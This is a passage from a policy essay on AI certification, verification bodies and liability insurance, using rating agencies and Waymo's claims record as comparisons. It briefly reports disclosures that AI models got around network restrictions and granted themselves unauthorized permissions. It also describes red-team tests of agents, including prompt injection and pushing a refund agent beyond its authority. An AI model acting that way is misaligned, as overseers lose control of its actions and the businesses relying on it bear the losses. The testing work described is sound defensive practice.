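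A developer also loses the right to use the evidence if it acted recklessly or worse, materially misled the IVO, or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. The last condition gives the IVO's findings some force after it issues the certificate, because a developer that ignores a required correction can't later present the certificate to a jury.

In any enforcement action by the attorney general or a state agency, the evidence of certification is inadmissible and creates no presumption, inference or defence. It makes sense to treat private cases differently, because a jury in an injury case has to judge whether the company was careful, and hiring a competent verifier is relevant to that. In an enforcement case, the company would be defending itself with the approval of a body that the state had itself approved. Officials who feared that argument might investigate certified companies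 less, so the rule removes one way that certification could crowd out public enforcement.

The EU's AI Act is more favorable to companies in dealings with regulators. A high-risk AI system that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, though authorities can still investigate the system and show otherwise.

Connecticut soon replaced section 33 through a later law that also covers AI, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (2026). The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026) described the new section as substantially similar.

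SB 5 takes a similar approach to hiring software. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that an employer can't defend a discrimination claim by blaming the software, though courts may consider the employer's efforts to test for bias. The state does not require these tests, but an employer that skips them has less evidence to offer in its defense.

### Audits that the law requires

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes two stricter proposals. In May the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which would require the largest AI developers, those with revenue above $500m, to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have access to all the material it reasonably needs and would report any significant departures from the law. The attorney general could read the full report, and the developer would have to publish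 a summary. By July the governor had signalled that he would sign the bill.

In June two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of a federal bill that would require large developers to hire a government-licensed IVO twice a year to check their compliance and the adequacy of their safety plans. A federal centre would receive the results, refer problems to the attorney general and discipline IVOs that broke the rules. Developers would choose their own auditors under both this draft and SB 813, so neither provides fully independent scrutiny. Unlike SB 813, the federal draft would let public officials see the auditor's findings without waiting for a lawsuit.

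The auditing profession may not be ready to provide the voluntary audits that juries will hear about. In a letter opposing AB 1405, a related California bill, the Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in delaying mandatory audits, but their complaint also applies to voluntary ones.

Lawmakers who license IVOs also have to decide whether injured people can sue the IVOs. An IVO with legal immunity could lose its licence and reputation after certifying a dangerous system, but it would not pay damages. Credit rating agencies in the United States for decades claimed something close to that immunity.

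### Rating agencies in court

The rating agencies argued that the First Amendment protected ratings, like newspaper editorials, as opinions on matters of public interest. In 1999 a federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in a case against Moody's. A Colorado school district had hired other agencies to rate its bonds, and Moody's published a negative comment on the bonds during the sale. The court held that the comment was too vague to prove false.

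The free-speech defense was weaker for structured finance ratings. In 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss a case over ratings that the agencies had supplied to a select group of investors. She reasoned that these ratings did not deserve the protection given to ratings addressed to the public. An AI certifier that sends its report to a developer and a few of the developer's customers would be in a similar position.

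The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the largest public pension fund in the United States, sued Moody's, S&P and Fitch in 2009. It had invested about $1.3bn in three funds that held structured securities and had the agencies' highest ratings. CalPERS said it had relied on the agencies because they had seen the funds' holdings, which were confidential. The agencies tried to end the case early under a state law that protects speech on public issues. In 2014 a California appeals court agreed that the law covered the ratings but let the negligent misrepresentation claim proceed. S&P settled for $125m in 2015 and Moody's for $130m in 2016. Fitch had left the case in 2011 without paying.

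CalPERS had a strong claim partly because it could not have checked the ratings itself. A hospital that buys access to a closed AI model is in much the same position, and could reasonably say it relied on the certificate. A buyer that had full access but chose not to check the model would have a weaker case. Courts that excused such buyers would reward them for not checking, but rejecting their claims would leave some careless certifiers unpunished.

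A pedestrian hit by a certified driverless car has not relied on the certificate, and probably never knew it existed, so a claim for negligent misrepresentation would be of little use. The pedestrian would need a rule that certifiers owe a duty of care to the people their inspections are meant to protect, which is roughly what patients with PIP breast implants had to establish.

The federal government also sued S&P in 2013 over its ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs. S&P argued that its public promises of independence and objectivity were puffery, the legal term for sales talk that no reasonable person takes literally. The judge rejected this argument, and in 2015 S&P paid $1.375bn to settle with the Justice Department and a group of states.

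Most of the American cases ended in settlements, so courts rarely decided whether a rating had been negligent, but an Australian court did in 2012. The bank ABN Amro had designed complex notes, essentially leveraged bets on the credit of large companies, and S&P rated them AAA. Bathurst Regional Council and other local councils in New South Wales bought them in 2006 and lost more than 90% of their money within about two years. Justice Jayne Jagot of the Federal Court found that no reasonably competent agency could have given the notes that rating. S&P had used the bank's figure for the volatility of credit prices, a key input, without calculating its own, and the bank's figure was far too low.

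Jagot held that S&P owed the councils a duty of care although it had no contract with them. S&P knew that such investors would rely on the rating and could not reproduce the analysis. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2014. AI certifiers that accept a developer's own test results without repeating the tests would be making much the same mistake as S&P.

American securities law offered another way to hold rating agencies liable for their ratings. An accountant or other expert who consents to have an opinion included in a security's official offering document is liable to investors if the opinion is misleading, unless they can show that they investigated reasonably. Rule 436(g), which the SEC adopted in 1982, exempted recognised agencies from this liability for their ratings. In July 2010 Congress abolished the exemption through the Dodd-Frank Act, which also required federal agencies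 to remove ratings from their rules.

The rating agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include their ratings in offering documents. SEC rules still required many offering documents for asset-backed securities to state the ratings that the sale depended on, so issuers could not legally include the ratings or omit them, and sales stalled at once. SEC staff told Ford's finance arm that they would not object if it omitted the ratings, and in November they extended this relief indefinitely. Investors went on using ratings, and the agencies avoided expert liability.

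The agencies won because a market that depended on ratings could not function without their cooperation. Legislators who want AI certifiers to be liable would find it easier to impose liability before purchasing rules and contracts depend on certificates. Certifiers might then charge more or decline to certify the riskiest systems, and buyers could learn something about a system's risk from either response.

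### Insurance as a condition of operating

Before testing autonomous vehicles on public roads in California, a manufacturer must show that it could pay $5m in damages, using insurance, a surety bond (a third party's guarantee to pay) or proof of self-insurance. The amount does not depend on the company's record, and a self-insured manufacturer can satisfy the rule without any outsider assessing its cars. Texas's 2017 law on automated vehicles required only the cover that ordinary cars need, which is $30,000 for each injured person and $60,000 for all injuries in one crash. The same car could meet both rules, so neither figure is much evidence of its safety.

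California's Department of Motor Vehicles deals with safety through separate permit conditions. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Its stated reasons, none of which concerned insurance, were that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

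A requirement to insure can still lead to scrutiny indirectly, as it did with boilers. But $5m is small compared with the harm that a software fault across a whole fleet could cause, and the self-insurance option lets the largest companies avoid insurers.

British law separates compensation from safety approval more explicitly. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, who don't have to prove a fault in the software. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. A 2024 law makes the government responsible for authorising self-driving vehicles, against a standard at least as high as that of a careful and competent human driver. An insurer's willingness to cover a car does not count as authorisation.

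Under American rules on commercial rocket launches, public officials, unusually, assess the danger before an insurer prices the cover. The Federal Aviation Administration estimates the largest loss to the public that a launch could plausibly cause, ignoring outcomes less likely than about one in ten million. It uses that estimate to set the amount of liability insurance the operator must buy, up to $500m. The agency reviews the safety of the launch separately before granting a licence.

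## Evidence from AI systems that are already insured or certified

AI agents usually reach customers without an official estimate of how much harm they could do, like the one made for a rocket launch. Private firms have begun to sell tests, certificates and insurance for these agents instead, but the evidence on these products is thin and comes mostly from their sellers. The evidence on driverless cars is better, because they have driven far enough for an insurer to compare claims against them with claims against human drivers.

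### Who does what in AIUC-1

AIUC announced its launch in July 2025 with $15m from investors. It planned to write a standard for AI agents, arrange audits against it, and offer liability cover priced according to how safe each system was (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). The standard, AIUC-1, now has more than 50 requirements.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* describes how AIUC and its auditors divide the work. AIUC submitted it in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first auditor AIUC authorised, gives the order of the steps.

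| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the standard and update it every quarter | AIUC, advised by a group of corporate security chiefs |
| Choose which agent to certify | The vendor that wants the certificate |
| Look for gaps and help to close them | AIUC, with the vendor |
| Run the technical tests | AIUC |
| Collect evidence on policies and controls | An auditor that AIUC accredits and the vendor chooses |
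| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Design, price and sell the insurance | AIUC, on behalf of an insurer |
| Pay claims | The insurer |

Schellman estimates that the whole process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. Other auditors have joined since February 2026. BSI, the British standards company, also audits vendors' controls, and Sensiba, an American firm, has provisional accreditation.

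The vendor has a lot of freedom at the second step. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit includes. A company with ten agents could certify only its least risky one. Schellman says that companies typically start with the riskiest agent, but a buyer would have to read the audit report to check whether a particular vendor did.

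AIUC helps the vendor fix its agent before running the tests. This probably makes agents safer, since a vendor may fix faults it would otherwise have shipped. But it also means that most vendors who persist will presumably pass. In the earlier model of checking, a buyer needed to know how often unsafe systems pass, and a buyer can't learn that from the existence of a certificate.

AIUC apparently does not pay claims itself. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI, cites media reports that AIUC works as an underwriting agent. It designs and prices the policies, a licensed insurer issues them, and AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on claims staying low. Beazley, a London insurer, is reportedly one of its partners. A large claim would therefore cost the insurer up to the policy limit and might cost AIUC some of its commission. Some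 critics compare the arrangement with issuer-pays credit ratings because one firm performs so many of the steps.

### What the tests cover

Certification involves thousands of simulated attacks and difficult requests, which AIUC models on real incidents. The tests check for invented answers, leaks of private data, harmful outputs and unsafe use of tools, such as payment software. They also include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

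AIUC's submission shows how tests and paperwork fit together, using the example of an agent that pays a refund it has no authority to pay. The vendor provides the settings that limit the agent's payment tools and spending, along with records of past tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The final report records what failed, what the vendor repaired and what risk remains. This is a good way to find faults that cost a company money every week, and it examines the agent's actions as well as its procedures.

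AIUC-1 requires less of vendors on the largest dangers. One of its six areas, society, covers misuse of AI for cyberattacks and catastrophes. Vendors must "implement or document" guardrails against these, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy a requirement in this area. The weaker requirements are unsurprising, because the security chiefs who advise AIUC work for large companies that buy AI agents and worry first about their own losses. The crash tests that car insurers fund have a similar gap.

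AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns once a year. The certificate lasts 12 months. Mindgard found no published rule on what happens to a vendor that fails a quarterly test, such as a deadline for fixing the problem. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

Agents can also change between tests. In its submission, AIUC lists changes that should lead a bank to reassess an agent, including a new version of its underlying model, new instructions, new tools and wider permissions. If a vendor adopts a new model a week after its quarterly test, the certificate could be out of date for nearly three months. Monthly tests would shorten that period but cost more. Buyers could also require the vendor to tell them about such changes.

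### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs sells speech-generation software that customers use to build voice agents that answer calls, make sales and schedule appointments. On 11 February 2026, AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) announced that ElevenLabs had earned AIUC-1 certification and taken out an insurance policy linked to it. The January revision of AIUC-1 had added requirements for voice agents.

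If the facts in the announcement are accurate, ElevenLabs' system went through more than 5,000 simulations, AIUC certified it, and at least one insurer agreed to cover it. The policy could pay out if, for instance, an agent gave a customer wrong information. This is evidence of scrutiny. The insurer also stands to lose money if certain things go wrong, a risk TRUSTe never took for the websites that carried its seal.

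The announcement also says that the tests "proved the robustness" of the product, but it gives no test results. It says that ElevenLabs was the first company to prove that certification-backed insurance works at scale, but the policy had only just begun and had no claims record to support this. The announcement doesn't name the insurer or state the premium, policy limit, deductible or exclusions. Its description would fit a policy limit of $100,000 or $50m.

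An agent that passes every test could still fail many times in use. If it passes 5,000 independent tests, a statistician can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.06% of the time on tests of that kind, which still allows up to 600 failures in a million conversations. The failure rate with ordinary callers would probably be lower, because they are easier to deal with than simulated attackers. But Mindgard explains that the 5,000 tests include many variations on the same attack. If they amount to only 500 independent tests, the limit rises to about 0.6%, or 6,000 failures in a million.

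According to the announcement, customers run more than three million agents on ElevenLabs' platform. Customers give their agents different instructions and connect them to different systems, so the risk varies by agent. AIUC acknowledges in its submission that a supplier's certificates don't by themselves show that a bank has configured a particular use of AI safely. A company that uses ElevenLabs should therefore treat the certificate as evidence about the product it bought and still test the agents it builds.

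### Limits, exclusions and silent cover

The coverage on offer is small compared with what a large AI company could owe. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to a limit of $50m, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times reprinted in October 2026. Chaucer and Armilla AI offer AI liability limits of $25m or more per organisation, supported by certification of the customer's model (*Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI*, February 2026).

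If system B from the earlier example caused its $10bn loss, a $50m policy would pay 0.5% of it. George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells AI insurance, told the Journal that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells that much. Trout and colleagues think limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and catastrophe models.

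Dedicated policies can also exclude the behaviour buyers fear most. The Bloomberg Law article *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, republished by the law firm Hunton, reports that some cover only models the customer has declared, used for their declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain, which might rule out most agents built on large language models. A buyer who knows only that a vendor has AI insurance can't tell whether it covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

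Insurers are preparing to remove AI losses from ordinary policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. One removes bodily injury, property damage and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). ISO is considering another for AI agents.

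Bloomberg Law cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. That total may make the exclusions look more widespread among insurers than they are. If the review counted each form in each state separately, 16 insurers that each filed all three ISO forms in all 49 states would account for 2,352 of the filings.

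Insurers also don't necessarily use the exclusions they file. AIG told the Journal that it adopts ISO's forms automatically, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to go to other insurers. Competition might therefore slow the adoption of exclusions, just as it sometimes stops D&O underwriters from asking hard questions.

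Most AI risk remains in policies that don't mention it, which is called silent cover. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that silent cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Insurers who don't ask about AI can't know the share precisely. The Journal attributes a similar figure to the broker Aon, but three Aon employees are among Trout's co-authors, so it may well be the same estimate.

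Some people in the industry think the warnings are exaggerated and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. AIUC does profit if companies worry about gaps in their cover. But Marsh, which opposes exclusions, also expects "genuinely novel exposures" from agents. Even if the true share were 70%, most premiums companies pay today would not reflect the safety of their AI.

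*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the research institute RAND in September 2026, compared AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings. It found that incorrect or misleading information was the dominant problem in the incidents, while lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. This difference matters for premiums as a safety signal because liability insurers pay for lawsuits. An insurer that set prices from past suits might charge a developer mainly for the risk that it had copied books or images, even though misleading answers harm users more often. The report also identified five ways AI could cause losses across many policies at once, a risk that a record of separate incidents would understate.

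### Prices that nobody publishes

None of the announcements above includes a premium. ElevenLabs' has no figures at all, and Chaucer and Armilla's has limits but no prices. In *AIUC $40m*, a September 2026 post about AIUC's latest $40m fundraising, Neely (2026), who advises companies, tells directors that "The premium becomes the audit". He also writes that the price of trusting an AI agent "now has a number on it", but he doesn't give the number.

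The pricing formulas that American insurers file with state regulators might show how they charge for AI cover, as they did for cyber cover, but they wouldn't show an individual customer's answers or the price it paid. Insurers at Lloyd's of London, the market behind Armilla and Testudo, usually sell specialist cover in the United States under rules that don't require them to file their rates. AI cover is also so new that underwriters probably set many prices by judgement.

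In practice, outsiders learn only whether a company has cover. Suppose an insurer sells $5m of cover for $50,000 a year to a developer it considers safe, and for $1m a year to one it considers dangerous. Both developers can announce that an insurer has tested their system and agreed to cover it. Buyers who see only the announcements can't tell that one developer pays 20 times as much as the other. The developer with the lower premium could publish it to stand out, but it would have to publish the terms of its cover too.

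Private premiums may still make systems safer. If insurers set prices partly by test scores, as Trout and colleagues recommend, a developer pays less when it improves its system. Rune Kvist, one of AIUC's founders, told Goldman that certified systems could get better terms, much as drivers do for cars with airbags. This incentive can work even if outsiders never see the price, just as nuclear operators respond to safety grades that are kept from the public.

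### Who treats cover as assurance

Sellers clearly want customers to read insurance as a sign of safety. The Journal reported that the largest AI developers can buy special policies, which insurers offer partly to calm worried investors and regulators. It called the simulations that insurers often run before offering cover "a de facto audit" and argued that a policy shows an outsider looked at the risk, even if the limit is far below the possible loss.

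That argument is sound up to the policy limit, but the insurer has no financial reason to examine losses beyond it. The report doesn't quote any regulator or investor who felt reassured, so it is better evidence that the sales pitch exists than that it works.

There is more evidence that corporate buyers want cover and certificates, though much of it comes from sellers. Trout and colleagues cite a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, in which over 90% of business leaders wanted cover tailored to generative AI and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Schellman says large buyers increasingly ask vendors about AI governance. Fin, which sells AI customer service agents, presents the certificate in *AIUC-1 Certification* as a way for buyers to judge whether someone has tested the risks. Zeltser is more cautious and says the clearest reason for a vendor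 to get certified would be that its buyers ask for it.

The survey doesn't show whether businesses wanted the money or the reassurance, and the same is true of insurance requirements in contracts. Bloomberg Law advises companies to include these requirements in their contracts with AI vendors, alongside clauses on who pays for what. A hospital that requires a vendor to carry $5m of cover wants to be sure that somebody can pay if the software fails. As with California's $5m rule for autonomous vehicles, a safe vendor and a dangerous one could both meet the requirement. The requirement replaces checking the software only if the hospital's staff end their review once they have the insurance document, and nobody seems to have measured how often they do.

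A hospital could make better use of the requirement by asking for the policy itself. If the policy excluded patient injuries, or any action that a human hadn't approved, the hospital would learn which risks the insurer didn't want to cover. Neely, despite his slogan, also tells directors to ask what the insurer excluded.

Anthropic's stock offering gives little sign that investors rely on insurance. In disclosures quoted by Bloomberg Law, the company warns that models have got around network restrictions and given themselves unauthorized permissions, and concedes that developers can't fully control what a model does. The offering reportedly attracted orders for six times the available shares, while the insurance disclosures received far less attention. Investors may have judged the risks acceptable for other reasons, such as the company's growth. Kvist, who has a commercial interest because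 he sells insurance, told the Journal that the planned offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI were drawing attention to gaps in insurance.

The Financial Stability Board's consultation is a better guide to what regulators are considering. By AIUC's account, the draft discusses certifications and outside attestations as ways for financial firms to check their AI suppliers, with the caveat that such tools may not show whether a firm can integrate a system safely. AIUC asked the board to go further and say that a supplier's certificate doesn't reduce the firm's own responsibility. AIUC wrote that certificates should "never substitute for" the judgement of firms and supervisors, and that relying on a few certifiers could produce "correlated false confidence". AIUC acknowledged its commercial interest, but this advice is more credible than its sales material because it would lose some business if regulators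 followed the advice.

Insurance that protects executives might also influence safety. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force on AI, suggested that it could strengthen a voluntary industry agreement on safety controls. An insurer might refuse to pay an executive's legal costs if staff had reported the safety problem internally under the agreement. This threat could make executives act on such reports, but it could also make them prefer that nobody wrote them. California's committee staff had a similar worry that a legal shield would discourage companies from examining their own systems.

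### Waymo's claims record

The strongest case for using insurance data as evidence of safety comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Waymo worked with Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, to compare liability claims against its cars with claims against human drivers. A liability claim arises when a crash injures someone else or damages their property.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) summarises the first comparison, which covered San Francisco and the Phoenix area. Waymo supplied its claims and mileage. Swiss Re supplied claims against privately owned cars in the same zip codes, so that the human drivers faced similar streets and traffic. Waymo's driverless cars had no injury claims and 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, against 3.26 property damage claims for the human drivers.

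Over the study's 3.8 million miles, those rates mean about three property claims, compared with about 12 for human drivers. The main weakness is that Swiss Re had to estimate how far the human drivers had driven. If they drove further than it estimated, their true claim rate was lower. But for the two rates to be equal, they would have had to drive more than four times as far as estimated, which is hard to believe.

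*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on how to price insurance for driverless cars, describes two comparisons. The second covered 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin.

| Waymo compared with | Fewer property damage claims | Fewer bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Human drivers of the newest cars, with modern safety aids | 86% | 90% |

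Waymo's cars are newer than the average American car, but the second row shows that this explains only a little of the difference.

The same paper describes a separate comparison based on police reports from 7.1 million miles of Waymo driving. It found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes that injured anyone. The reduction in crashes is smaller than the reduction in claims, perhaps because the police data include crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo and nobody had a claim against Waymo. The injury results from the two comparisons are closer. The similar finding from police records is useful support because Waymo supplied much of the data and has a great deal to gain from a good result.

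Waymo reports that its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. Much more evidence is now available, but the claims comparison still covers only 25.3 million miles.

The data are informative partly because collisions are common and hard to hide. The owner of a dented car usually notices and has a reason to claim, so the count depends less on Waymo's honesty than a company's own incident reports would. The claims also come mostly from people outside the car, whose injuries a safety test designed for car buyers might miss. Swiss Re could compare Waymo's claims with those of a very large number of human drivers in the same places.

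Waymo and Swiss Re published Waymo's claim frequency directly, without relying on its premium. Claim frequency is one of the two factors in the pure premium, but unlike the premium Waymo pays, it does not reflect the policy limit, the insurer's costs or competition.

Even at this scale, claims provide much less evidence about rare harms. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect about 0.3 deaths in 25.3 million miles, with about a 74% chance of none. At 200 million miles, the chance of none falls to about 9%, so the record is beginning to provide evidence about deaths. It can't yet be used to estimate the chance that one bad software update makes thousands of cars fail on the same day. Past claims are also a weaker guide when the cars move to a city with snow or other conditions they haven't driven in.

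An insurer could try the same comparison with voice agents. Suppose human call centres cause three liability claims per million calls, and the insurer wants to find out whether an agent causes half as many. It would need about nine million calls to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A platform with millions of agents could supply that many. The insurer would also need to know how many calls the agents handled, and to find human staff who did similar work for similar customers.

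There is much too little data for this so far. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, reports just over 700 American lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025, involving many different products and kinds of harm. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their data on incidents and near misses, and AIUC asked the Financial Stability Board for a common way to classify them. Better records would help, but many failures of voice agents would never reach an insurer. Unlike a driver whose car is hit by a taxi, a caller wrongly told that she isn't entitled to a $40 refund may not realize anything went wrong.

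## Whether insurance would displace independent scrutiny of autonomous AI

Few AI agents have a claims record like Waymo's, so outsiders who want to know whether an agent is safe have to examine it or trust someone who has. Insurers and certifiers offer to examine agents for them, much as rating agencies assessed mortgage securities for buyers.

| | Structured-finance ratings before 2008 | AI insurance premiums | Insurer certificates such as AIUC-1 |
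|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The issuer | The company buying cover | The company seeking the certificate |
| Who bears the loss if the assessment is wrong | Investors | The insurer up to the policy limit, and victims above it | Buyers and victims, plus any insurer that relied on the certificate |
| What could make losses arrive together | A fall in house prices | A fault in a model that many policyholders use | The same fault, or a danger that the standard test misses |
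| Whether outsiders see it | Usually | No | They see the certificate but rarely the test results |
| Whether rules reward it | Yes, through lower capital requirements and access to restricted funds | Hardly, since laws that require cover don't require a low price | Slightly, as evidence in some lawsuits |
| How soon errors show | When house prices fall | Within months for common failures, perhaps decades for catastrophes | The same |

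The company under assessment pays in all three cases, but AIUC's terms may be somewhat better than the rating agencies' were. Its founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, said in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that AIUC compares a customer's controls with the standard and then agrees a five- or six-figure price for the year, before the tests. Its fee therefore seems not to depend on a favourable result, unlike the agencies' fees in Bolton and colleagues' model. But the customer decides each year whether to renew, which gives AIUC a reason to keep it happy.

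AI losses could arrive together more suddenly than mortgage losses did. Borrowers defaulted over months and years, whereas a faulty update to a popular model could reach every company that uses it on the same day. But the developer might be able to withdraw the update within hours, which nobody could do with a bad mortgage.

The two cases currently differ most in their legal rewards. Under the 2001 rules, a bank needed 60% less capital for AAA securities than for the same amount of home loans. No law gives an AI company a comparable benefit for a certificate or a low premium, but a legislature or a large public buyer could change that quickly.

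Insurers' errors about everyday failures should also be discovered sooner. A company whose agent invents refunds will get complaints within weeks, and its insurer may get a claim within the year. A buyer worried about such failures has better reason to trust an insurer than investors had to trust a AAA rating, but someone worried about a rare catastrophe does not.

### Routes to crowding out

Legal credit is the route best supported by evidence from finance, where insurers changed which securities they kept and bought when the capital rules changed. Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that a developer with a liability shield gains only from doing what earns the shield, whereas it would otherwise gain from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. California removed the shield from SB 813 before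 the bill became law, so this route is mostly closed there for now.

A statute can also displace public scrutiny directly. In July 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the successor to their discussion draft. The bill would make the largest AI developers hire licensed IVOs. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, explains that it would override new state rules on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for the most capable models. A state that distrusted the IVOs could not pass a law requiring a second audit of catastrophic risk. But federal officials would receive an assessment every six months and could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. They have no such powers today, so the bill could increase public scrutiny overall.

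Sellers openly offer shorter procurement checks. Schellman, AIUC's first authorised auditor, presented the standard as an answer to several problems, including procurement slowed by "bespoke risk assessments", which are the buyer's own checks. If a hundred buyers send a vendor nearly identical questionnaires, one good test could replace most of them with little loss of safety, but it could not replace a hospital's questions about how the agent will use its patient records. Kvist says that AIUC's report leaves the final decision to the buyer. So far the evidence that buyers will cut back their own checks consists of sales material, which shows what sellers hope buyers will do.

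Insurers may also share their findings only with their customers. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover an AI agent after finding that it can be persuaded to transfer money. The developer could then buy cover from an insurer with an easier test, and nobody else would hear about the fault. The closest documented precedent is in cyber insurance, where lawyers kept investigators' findings from policyholders. But private testing crowds out independent scrutiny only if the developer would otherwise have given access to someone free to publish. If it would have given access to nobody, the insurer's test is an improvement, because the developer at least learns of the fault.

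Certifiers could hire evaluators away from public work. King expects licensed IVOs to attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from the world's AI safety institutes, many of which are government bodies. He sees this as a point in the bill's favour, but he also wants Congress to invest heavily in the government's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Without that investment, the centre could lose staff just when it needs them to judge the IVOs' work. Over time, private demand would probably lead more people to train as evaluators. The loss of public evaluators is a forecast, not yet supported by data on how many have moved.

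Finally, a company may treat a certificate for one task as permission to give an agent more autonomy. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and gets 1% wrong, and a clerk who approves each payment catches nine in ten of the errors. Then 10 wrong refunds go out each month. If the company removes the clerk because of the certificate, 100 go out, though the agent and its test results haven't changed. The Swiss survey gives some indirect support for this concern, because a label raised trust in qualities it did not cover.

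Insurers could help close this last route. According to Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*, they are beginning to distinguish AI that people supervise from AI that runs with little or no intervention. A policy that covered refunds only when a clerk approved them would make it expensive to remove the clerk. AIUC is also experimenting with certificates for one customer's use of an agent, which would be harder to apply to other uses than a certificate for the whole product.

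### The case for compulsory insurance

Weil thinks insurance would improve scrutiny and should be required by law. He starts from the same worry that people have about rating agencies, which is that IVOs will compete to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. Supporters of IVOs reply that the government can revoke a lenient IVO's licence. Weil answers that officials would need the expertise to second-guess technical judgements, and that a government with that expertise would have much less need for IVOs.

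An insurer, he argues, loses money on claims if it underestimates the risk and loses customers if it overestimates it. It also has a reason to monitor the developer throughout the policy, and can make cover conditional on repairs. It could hire the specialists an IVO would hire, or pay an independent firm to evaluate the system. The evaluator would then be working for a client that wants to know about the system's problems.

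Weil also sees the history of product testing as support for insurers. UL earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers. He says manufacturers can now pay for its tests without much harm because the people who buy a product such as a lamp are usually the people it might injure, and they want it to be safe. But an AI agent may attack a company that never bought it. Car insurance deals better with harm to people other than the buyer. Nearly every American state requires drivers to insure against injuring others, and the insurers' crash-testing institute now rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

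In Weil's scheme, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. Policies would run for a year and apply to the developer's whole business. A large new training run, or a decision to release a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it), would lead the insurer to reassess the developer. Insurers would charge more where the risk was hard to judge, so a developer could lower its premium by letting them see more. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses.

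He concedes that the premium is a reliable signal only where the insurer's own capital is at stake. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16tn, and no insurer could pay for an AI disaster on that scale. He suggests requiring all leading developers to share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators must. He also suggests a government backstop and punitive damages for near misses, scaled to the disaster that nearly happened. He thinks insurers would also reduce the largest risks indirectly, since stronger containment and closer monitoring prevent both small and large losses.

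This argument is good for frequent losses but weaker for rare ones, even below the policy limit. Suppose the law requires $1bn of cover and a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster at least that large. A careful insurer adds $1m to the premium for that risk. A rival that ignores the risk can charge $1m less, and has a 99% chance of going ten years without the claim. The rival will pay for its mistake if the disaster happens, as Weil says, but by then it may have taken most of the careful insurer's customers. Ambac and MBIA had capital at stake on every CDO they guaranteed before 2008, but that did not make them careful enough.

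Weil also underestimates how much the government would need to know. It would have to decide how much cover is enough and which exclusions to allow, since a policy could otherwise meet a $1bn requirement while excluding most of the danger. For rocket launches, public officials estimate the possible loss themselves before setting the required cover.

Trout proposes a different mandate that deals with underpricing by limiting competition. He wants the law to encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, to cover the few largest developers for the catastrophes that other policies exclude. Developers could not insure themselves through pure captives or switch to a more lenient insurer. But a mutual would belong to the companies it inspects, and they might prefer to keep its findings private, as nuclear operators do with their grades.

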